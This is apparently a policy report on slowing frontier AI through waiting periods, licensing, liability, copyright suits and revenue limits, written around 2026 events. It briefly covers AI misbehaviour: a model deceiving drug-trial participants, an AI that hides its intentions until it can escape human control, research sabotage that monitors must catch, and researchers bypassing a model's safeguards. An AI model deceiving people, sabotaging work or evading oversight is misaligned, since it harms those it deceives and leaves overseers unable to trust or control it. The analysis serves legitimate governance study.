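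Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the 60- to 90-day wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. The Straits Times attributes the difference in length between the two waits to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic's shares had been publicly traded for less than two weeks when the essay appeared.

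Gould and Bostock conclude that even the longer wait would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland would also like a longer wait, but he welcomes the 14-day one, partly as practice. Anthropic will have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier and which uses count as capability research, and its embedded evaluators could check whether employees follow the rule. If they found the two-week wait easy to evade, Congress would have time to fix the problem before making a longer wait compulsory.

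The experiment would achieve more if other companies copied it. Amodei expects them to copy good practices, partly because new recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. But he acknowledges that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks spreading Anthropic's practices doesn't justify speeding up the field, since he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

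## Licensing and government approval of models

Under an approval system, a company must wait until a government or an authorized evaluator gives it permission to proceed. A waiting period, by contrast, ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned about the model by then. How much an approval system slows frontier AI depends mostly on what the company needs permission to do.

### Permission to train, to use and to release

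A government could require permission to train a model, to use it inside the company, or to release it to customers. The invented company from the earlier example has just finished Model A and would finish Model B 120 days later. If a regulator takes 90 days to approve A for release, customers wait, but the company's researchers use A from the start and B still arrives on day 120. If the regulator also forbids internal use for those 90 days, B arrives on day 150. If the company instead needs permission to start training B and waits 90 days for it, B could arrive as late as day 210.

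A short wait for permission to train matters less for later models, because research continues during the wait, as it does while Anthropic postpones pretraining. A refusal is much more serious, because a company can't benefit from better algorithms if it isn't allowed to train a model with them.

Requiring approval before release mainly affects customers and revenue. A delayed release can slow other developers, who use released models in their own research or distill them. It also leaves the company with less money for chips, though this takes time to affect research. In the short run, the delay could slightly speed up the company's next model, because chips that would have served customers can be used for experiments.

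### What the US government did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the Trump administration began to reconsider its hands-off approach to AI. A draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, who remained influential from outside the White House, got the period cut to 30 days and kept it voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory.

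Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing of AI models, and it sets no limits on training or internal use.

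On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defense partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter under export law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

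The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Sacks, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*, gave a different account. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

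Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Fortune, 2026). The government withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a public launch that day but limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default, but called it the strongest path to a broader release in the following weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The model was released to the public on July 9.

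### Whether this is licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He had made the same argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He writes that no single step created the system, but that the government now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether companies may share their models with foreign governments.

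Conner works for a left-leaning think tank and distrusts Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded in June that the order had led to involuntary preapproval in practice.

The law gives less support for such a system. Just Security, another legal publication, argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system without a basis in statute. According to its article *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the letter to Anthropic probably relied on a 2018 export law, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often done this for chip sales to China, but never for all foreigners' access to a model.

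The letter also applied inside the company, because it covered foreign employees. But an export rule is a poor way to control research, since American employees can train and use a model without exporting anything. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* suggests that a government willing to block models over hacking could also forbid companies to fully automate AI development. That would probably require a different law.

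So the events of 2026 amount to a form of licensing for release, but not for training.

### The delay it caused

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days later than it had planned. Nobody seems to have shown that either event delayed the development of later models.

The formula for waiting periods gives a rough upper limit on the research time Anthropic lost. If all its researchers had lost access to the new models for 19 days, and those models made research 1.5 times as fast as the older ones did, the loss would have been 19 × (1 − 1/1.5), or about six days. The true figure was probably lower, because the order covered only foreign employees. Even a six-day loss would be far too small to show up in METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress.

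RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, warned in June that restrictions on releasing and exporting models threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Delays of two or three weeks are weak evidence for this. Longer delays could do more harm by reducing revenue and taking staff away from research. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved enough people from other teams to double the number working on its safeguards. If approval depended on safeguards, companies would move more people to work on them, which would slow capability research somewhat and make the released models safer.

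### The bills in Congress and the EU AI Act

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a rival draft in confidence until Politico published it on October 16. Like the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, both would let a company go ahead without advance permission unless somebody stops it.

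| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to | The European Commission |
| On what grounds | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | A breach of the rules, or a substantiated concern about serious risk |
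| What they can stop | Development, internal use and release | Release or use | Sale in the EU |

Both American texts define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act is the stricter of the two. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final one for 90 days, renewable on a new finding of danger. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

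This bill could slow frontier AI through its power to suspend development. But that power applies only when a catastrophic risk is "present or impending", which is hard to show for a model that a company hasn't finished training. A model that is safe in itself but helps to build a dangerous successor might not meet that standard either.

Before any emergency, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an "independent verification organization", a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would assess whether the company controls catastrophic risks well enough, which the Act defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weak standard for slowing AI, because someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could accept a very high risk. The evaluator would also have to report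 any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it. If efficiency improved threefold a year, then after two years a model as capable as one at today's threshold would need about 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover it.

The bill would also take time to work. The department would have 180 days to write the rules for evaluators, and companies would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. The bill is still in committee and expires with the current Congress in January. If a new version became law in March 2027, the evaluator rules would be due in September, two months after the AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

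Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department without needing a license, and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). To block a model, the department would have to convince a court that owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) adds that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

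The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Hashim prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act in some respects, such as its security rules and its treatment of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

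The draft is surprisingly weak, given that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants more regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed that the government be able to block or reverse their release if they failed safety tests. He also asked for protection against political favoritism. The export order came later that month, and Hashim thinks the draft is weak because Anthropic wants to protect itself from an administration that has already targeted it.

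The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that may pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must notify the European Commission, evaluate and reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

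However, the Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A company can train a model in the United States, use it to build the next one and postpone its European launch. The Act therefore gives the Commission little power to slow frontier development, though it may make companies more careful, especially since many have signed a voluntary code that includes assessing risks during training too.

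### Capture, favoritism and weak evaluators

A common objection to licensing is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that licensing could protect established companies by shutting out new ones. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by putting its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, thresholds a startup would not reach.

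Large companies could still capture the evaluators, who depend on them for business. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. They could lose their licenses if a model they had approved turned out to be unsafe. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, thinks this threat would make competing evaluators improve their methods. The threat would work best for failures that people can see and survive.

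Officials may also abuse the power to approve models. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could demand political concessions from a company in return for approving its model. Conner imagines the government giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election. If the framework were secret, the public might never find out. The FRONTIER Act includes written findings, time limits and court review, which would make such abuse easier to detect and challenge. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, though they might still use export law to restrict one for other reasons.

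Few people outside AI companies know how to evaluate a frontier model. The Foundation for American Innovation likes the FRONTIER Act's use of private specialists because the Commerce Department would not have to hire them all itself. But specialists can still miss weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards within days of the launch.

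### Safety cases and a legal maximum risk

Under the American bills, the government has to show that a model is dangerous. An approval system could instead require the company to show that its model is safe enough. Companies in nuclear power and some other dangerous industries do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

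For example, a company that wants a new model to do AI research might argue that the model can't sabotage the work without being caught. It would break this claim into smaller ones: that monitors read everything the model does, that they catch nearly all sabotage in tests, and that the model doesn't behave better in tests than in real work. An evaluator would then look for gaps. If nobody could establish the last claim, the company could not use the model for research, even if nobody had seen it do anything wrong. Unlike the American bills, a safety-case rule stops development when the evidence is unclear.

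In August, Lifland and colleagues described a system in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies could choose how to meet the limit, for instance by all switching to algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A company with a strong safety case could continue development and then use its better models for safety research.

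The choice of number would matter a great deal, because a 1% monthly risk adds up to 11% over a year, or 30% if three companies each took that risk independently. A monthly limit also doesn't account for how long development takes, so a company that slowed down without becoming safer would increase its total risk.

Lifland and colleagues consider this option ideal in principle but rank it last, because it takes longer to prepare and is hard to carry out. Estimates of existential risk are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them more easily than it could misuse a rule about compute. And if Westover is right that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model, a strict regulator would have to reject every such model, in effect imposing a moratorium, while a lenient regulator would cause no delay.

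The dispute over Fable 5 supports Westover's objection. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a single bypass justified withdrawing a model, even though the bypass's effects were far easier to test than whether a model would sabotage research. But a crude cap on research compute could give evaluators time to develop better methods, and a government could switch to safety cases later.

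### Limits on capability

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise only after companies had shown that their safeguards were adequate for the next level. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

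Pachocki suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or piece of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If the pieces that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. If that probability rises to one in ten, the perplexity falls to 10. A limit on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity.

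Perplexity takes little compute to measure during training and usually falls fairly predictably as a company adds compute, so a company could estimate before a large run whether it would break the perplexity limit. Because the limit would apply to training, it could slow the frontier directly. Nobody would have to judge how dangerous each new model was until companies wanted to loosen the limit.

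Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He said relying on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks rather than predicting text.

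Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI, but recent history supports his view. Reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models behind much of the acceleration in 2024, and a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed much of that progress. A company could also evade the limit by training its model to predict the test passages badly.

Lifland and colleagues suggest measuring capabilities with an index that combines many benchmarks, such as Epoch's, and keeping some tests private so that companies can't prepare for them. Such an index would capture gains from reinforcement learning, but only after a company had trained the model. A government could use perplexity to decide which training runs may start, and task-based tests to decide how a company may use the finished model.

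Nobody seems to have estimated how much delay a capability limit would cause. Each stop would last until companies had adequate safeguards for the next level, and companies would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. The delay would therefore depend mostly on how strictly the safeguards were judged. Deciding how strict to be is also the main difficulty with safety cases.

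## Liability and lawsuits

Most lawsuits start after somebody has been hurt, whereas a licensing authority can stop a model before then. But a company that expects to pay for accidents may slow down to avoid them. Courts can also order a company to stop doing something or to delete what it has built.

### What a plaintiff has to show

Tort law lets people sue those who harm them. It almost certainly covers some harms from AI already, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it America's default way of governing frontier AI. Most tort cases go through state courts, so the rules vary by state, while copyright is federal law.

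| Route | What the plaintiff must show | How it could slow development |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | More testing before use or release |
| Product liability | A defect in the product's design or warnings caused the harm | Redesign or withdrawal |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is uncommon and very risky even when done carefully, and it caused the harm | Fewer or later risky projects |
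| Copyright | The company copied protected work that the plaintiff owns (the company can reply that this was fair use) | Less training data, or more expensive data |
| Injunction | Money can't repair the harm, and an order to stop would be fair to both sides and serve the public | An end to the activity |
| Deletion order | The company obtained or copied the material unlawfully | Loss of a dataset or model |

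Lawsuits also take up a company's time and expose its secrets. A plaintiff with a plausible claim can usually demand relevant documents and question employees under oath. In 2025 a judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Such demands occupy lawyers and some engineers, but a large company can probably meet them without slowing its research.

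Strict liability gives AI developers more reason to delay than negligence does. A company that has taken every reasonable precaution isn't liable for negligence, however much risk remains. Under strict liability it would still pay for any harm that resulted, so it has a reason to ask whether it should build the model yet. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people are already liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would apply the same rule to frontier developers who cause a catastrophe.

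### When caution pays

A company takes a precaution when it expects to save more in damages than the precaution costs. In symbols, it acts if

q × d × min(L, A) > B,

where B is the cost of the precaution, d is how much it lowers the chance of an accident, L is the harm, A is the most the company can pay, and q is the chance that the victims sue and win.

Suppose that delaying a model by a month for more testing costs a company $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $300 billion accident from 2% to 1%. If the victims are sure to win in court and the company can pay in full, the delay reduces its expected damages by $3 billion, so it waits. If it can pay only $100 billion, the delay reduces them by $1 billion, so it releases the model on time. A company that could pay in full would also release on time if the victims had only an even chance of winning, because the delay would then reduce its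 expected damages by $1.5 billion.

Economists call a company that can't pay for the harm it does "judgment-proof". *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the legal economist Steven Shavell's argument that such companies disregard any liability beyond their assets. The paper is about small startups that sell AI-generated legal advice, but even the largest AI companies would be judgment-proof if an accident were bad enough, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

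### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that ordinary damages can't deter the worst outcomes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that companies pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In an example he gives in Noema, an AI running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and some become ill. The company can compensate these patients. But by using the system, it also risked that the AI would be cunning enough to behave well until it could escape human control. Weil would add punitive damages for that risk, on top of the patients' compensation.

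To make a company bear the whole expected cost of a catastrophe, the extra damages would have to equal

(chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe) / chance of a near miss.

If using a model carries a one in 100,000 chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $1 billion. If a near miss is 50% likely, the company should pay $2 billion when one happens. If a near miss is only 1% likely, the company should pay $100 billion, which it may again be unable to afford. So the method works best when small accidents are much more common than large ones.

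The Hugging Face break-in looks like a suitable case. Hugging Face could claim the cost of repairing its systems, and a court following Weil's rule would add damages for the chance that similar agents could have done something far worse. Present law makes such an award unlikely. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, though judges may consider harm that could have happened. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, about which experts disagree enormously, and a tenfold change in that estimate would change the added damages tenfold.

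Another objection is that companies might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. They could train a model never to do anything that looks alarming, without changing its goals. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil admits that this could happen. He proposes making the punitive damages depend on how closely the two risks are connected. If the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would do nothing about the catastrophe, the company would owe no punitive damages.

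Some catastrophes may come without a near miss first, for example if a misaligned AI waits for its chance. Weil concedes that liability would probably not deter these sufficiently, and he isn't sure that any politically realistic policy would. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that liability is also limited in dealing with racing, because a company that advances the frontier may cause its rivals to hurry and take less care, but a court can't sensibly make it pay for their accidents.

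Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, that AI companies impose risks on other people without paying for them. His argument is strongest for accidents whose damages a company can afford to pay. For larger accidents, it depends on legislators or judges adopting his near-miss rule in time.

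### What insurers could do

Weil would also require companies to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurers could charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them, and a company that couldn't get the required policy would have to wait. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company has little reason to insure against harm it doesn't have to pay for.

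Insurers are now mostly declining to cover AI risks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS argues that many businesses can't do anything they can't insure. The exclusions could therefore slow the spread of AI products, but they do little to directly slow research inside a frontier company, which can set aside its own money for claims.

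Expanding companies' liability could also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that strict liability can greatly raise what those people pay to insure against injury, possibly by more than the extra safety is worth to them. This objection is weaker for catastrophes, which ordinary insurance doesn't cover well.

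### Copyright and training data

Copyright has produced the largest payment so far, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on whether compancould train models on books without permission. Both found for the company on fair use, but each decision depended on the evidence in its own case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. In the suit against Meta, the judge said that such training would often be illegal and that the plaintiffs had argued their case badly. In the suit against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup allowed training on books the company had bought but not its use of pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

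Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. A judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, as Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Anthropic could have lost much more at trial. American law allows $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest awards for willful infringement, so damages for the same books could have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion.

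Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is small relative to its revenue. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July. If Anthropic earned between a third and two thirds of that, the settlement equals 8 to 16 days of its revenue. The company is paying in four installments until September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*.

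The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the AI company. ROSS Intelligence had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a competing search engine. The Third Circuit held on September 29, 2026 that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a very similar purpose.

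She also noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI. It only returned passages from existing court opinions. OpenAI can argue, as ROSS couldn't, that its models learn from books to produce something different. But a model that writes articles may compete with the newspapers it learned from. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, thinks the court's method matters more than its result, because the court asked what the training was for and gave little weight to ROSS having put a model between the copying and the product. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other plaintiffs to try this reasoning almost immediately.

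The next important ruling will probably come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a group of suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild and the *New York Times* filed two of them in 2023. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits that month.

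Even if OpenAI lost, training would more likely become more expensive than stop, because companies could buy books, license newspapers or use data from their own models. The richest companies could most easily afford this.

### Harm to users

Other suits allege that chatbots harmed the people who used them. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI in California. In one, a father alleges that ChatGPT's dark philosophical conversations led his 15-year-old son to kill himself. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive.

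On October 14, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. The eight mainly accuse the company of falsely telling parents and others that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

Most of these claims would change how OpenAI designs and advertises ChatGPT but have little effect on how fast it trains a successor. Iowa's suit also includes a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is part of how the company develops models. A court order restricting such tests would affect frontier research more directly than the other claims would.

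None of these lawsuits over copyright or harm to users seems to have measurably delayed a frontier model. Litigation is also much slower than AI development. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued ROSS in May 2020, and the appeals court didn't decide the fair-use question until September 2026. A suit filed today that took as long would be decided in 2033.

### What injunctions and deletion orders could reach

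An injunction could in principle stop a company from selling a model, using a dataset or running certain tests, but it wouldn't bind the company's rivals. Judges prefer to award money when money is enough, and they may suspend an injunction while the company appeals. A plaintiff also has to show a concrete injury of her own, so someone who fears a future AI disaster usually can't sue over it today.

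The Federal Trade Commission has already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models built from customers' photos without proper consent. The *New York Times* has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles, although judges may not agree that a model counts as a copy of its training data. Anthropic's settlement requires it to destroy its pirated files but lets it keep its models.

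Suppose a court made a company delete its best model, and retraining took 120 days. If that model made research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, the company would lose 120 × (1 − 1/1.5), or 40 days, by the formula for waiting periods. The loss would be far greater if the order covered all the company's models, which often share training data. But the world would gain only as much time as the next company needed to catch up, probably a few months at most.

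### Bills that would change who pays

Some members of Congress want to make AI companies easier to sue. Senate bill S.2937, from Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would let people sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or a product that was dangerous when sold. According to PolicyRisk, claimants would still have to prove that the product caused their injury, but a court could sometimes infer a defect from the incident. The bill, like the FRONTIER Act, expires in January.

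Others want less liability. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, supported it because he thought differing state liability rules would hold back small developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, answered that the ban would remove new forms of accountability and put nothing in their place. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

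One compromise is to limit developers' liability in return for other obligations. The private governance framework would protect developers from some tort claims if they met the standards of an approved private body. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors strict, limited and exclusive liability for certain catastrophic accidents, which means that the developer alone pays, up to a fixed amount, without proof of carelessness. The United States has a similar arrangement for nuclear power. A fixed limit makes the risk easier to insure but leaves a company with no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

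### Suing in order to slow AI

Most people who sue AI companies want compensation, payment for their work or safer products. The Future of Life Institute comes closer to using liability to slow AI development, since it published the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause and now promotes strict liability. Weil wants companies to bear the risks they create. Under his scheme, a company that found a way to move fast safely would have no reason to slow down.

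Anyone who sues mainly for delay risks making the law worse for later plaintiffs. If Judge Stein and the appeals court decide that training is fair use, AI companies will face less legal uncertainty and may find it easier to raise money. Anthropic's settlement set no precedent on that question.

Small companies also suffer more from being sued. ROSS closed in 2021, citing the cost of the Westlaw suit, more than five years before it lost the appeal. A startup has to pay its lawyers even if it wins. Weil argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that a startup with a harmless product should have little to fear, because liability adjusts to the danger a company creates. That may be true of damages, but not of legal fees. Lawsuits could therefore remove small competitors without slowing the frontier companies.

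Lawsuits can also make companies more secretive. The state attorneys general cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, so the company's lawyers may advise it to publish less after the next accident. Researchers would then learn less from near misses, and the auditors and evaluators that other partial measures rely on would get fewer candid answers.

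## Restricting the use of AI to cut the revenue that funds training

Limits on who may use AI, and for what, would reduce an AI company's revenue, whereas damages and settlements take money it has already earned. If schools, hospitals and offices buy less AI, the company has less to spend and investors become more cautious, so it orders fewer chips and its research slows. Most supporters of such limits want to protect pupils, patients or jobs, and would slow frontier AI only as a side effect.

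### From a lost sale to a slower model

In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) describe a "compute feedback loop", in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better AI. They put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. In July, Todd counted $100 billion, which was already more than superforecasters had expected by December.

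Both totals combine revenue counted in two ways. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. According to Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's.

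In 2025 investors covered more than half of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent. OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and expenses of $9.7 billion. In the first half of 2026, however, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and had an operating loss of $0.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sales therefore covered about 96% of its operating costs, which included $9.7 billion for research and development, according to R&D World. Losing customers would hurt Anthropic's research budget much more now than it would have a year earlier.

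Restricting use would still take time to affect training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the stock market filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, before it sold shares to the public. Its compute spending was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter and is quadrupling each year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If that growth continued, $131 billion would pay for about 15 months of compute even with no revenue, ignoring other costs. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute, so many of the chips will arrive even if it loses its customers.

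Some of the spending is on short-term commitments, which are easier to cut. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that these made up $5 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter, and that they cost much more than multi-year contracts for similar compute. A company whose sales fell could let them lapse first.

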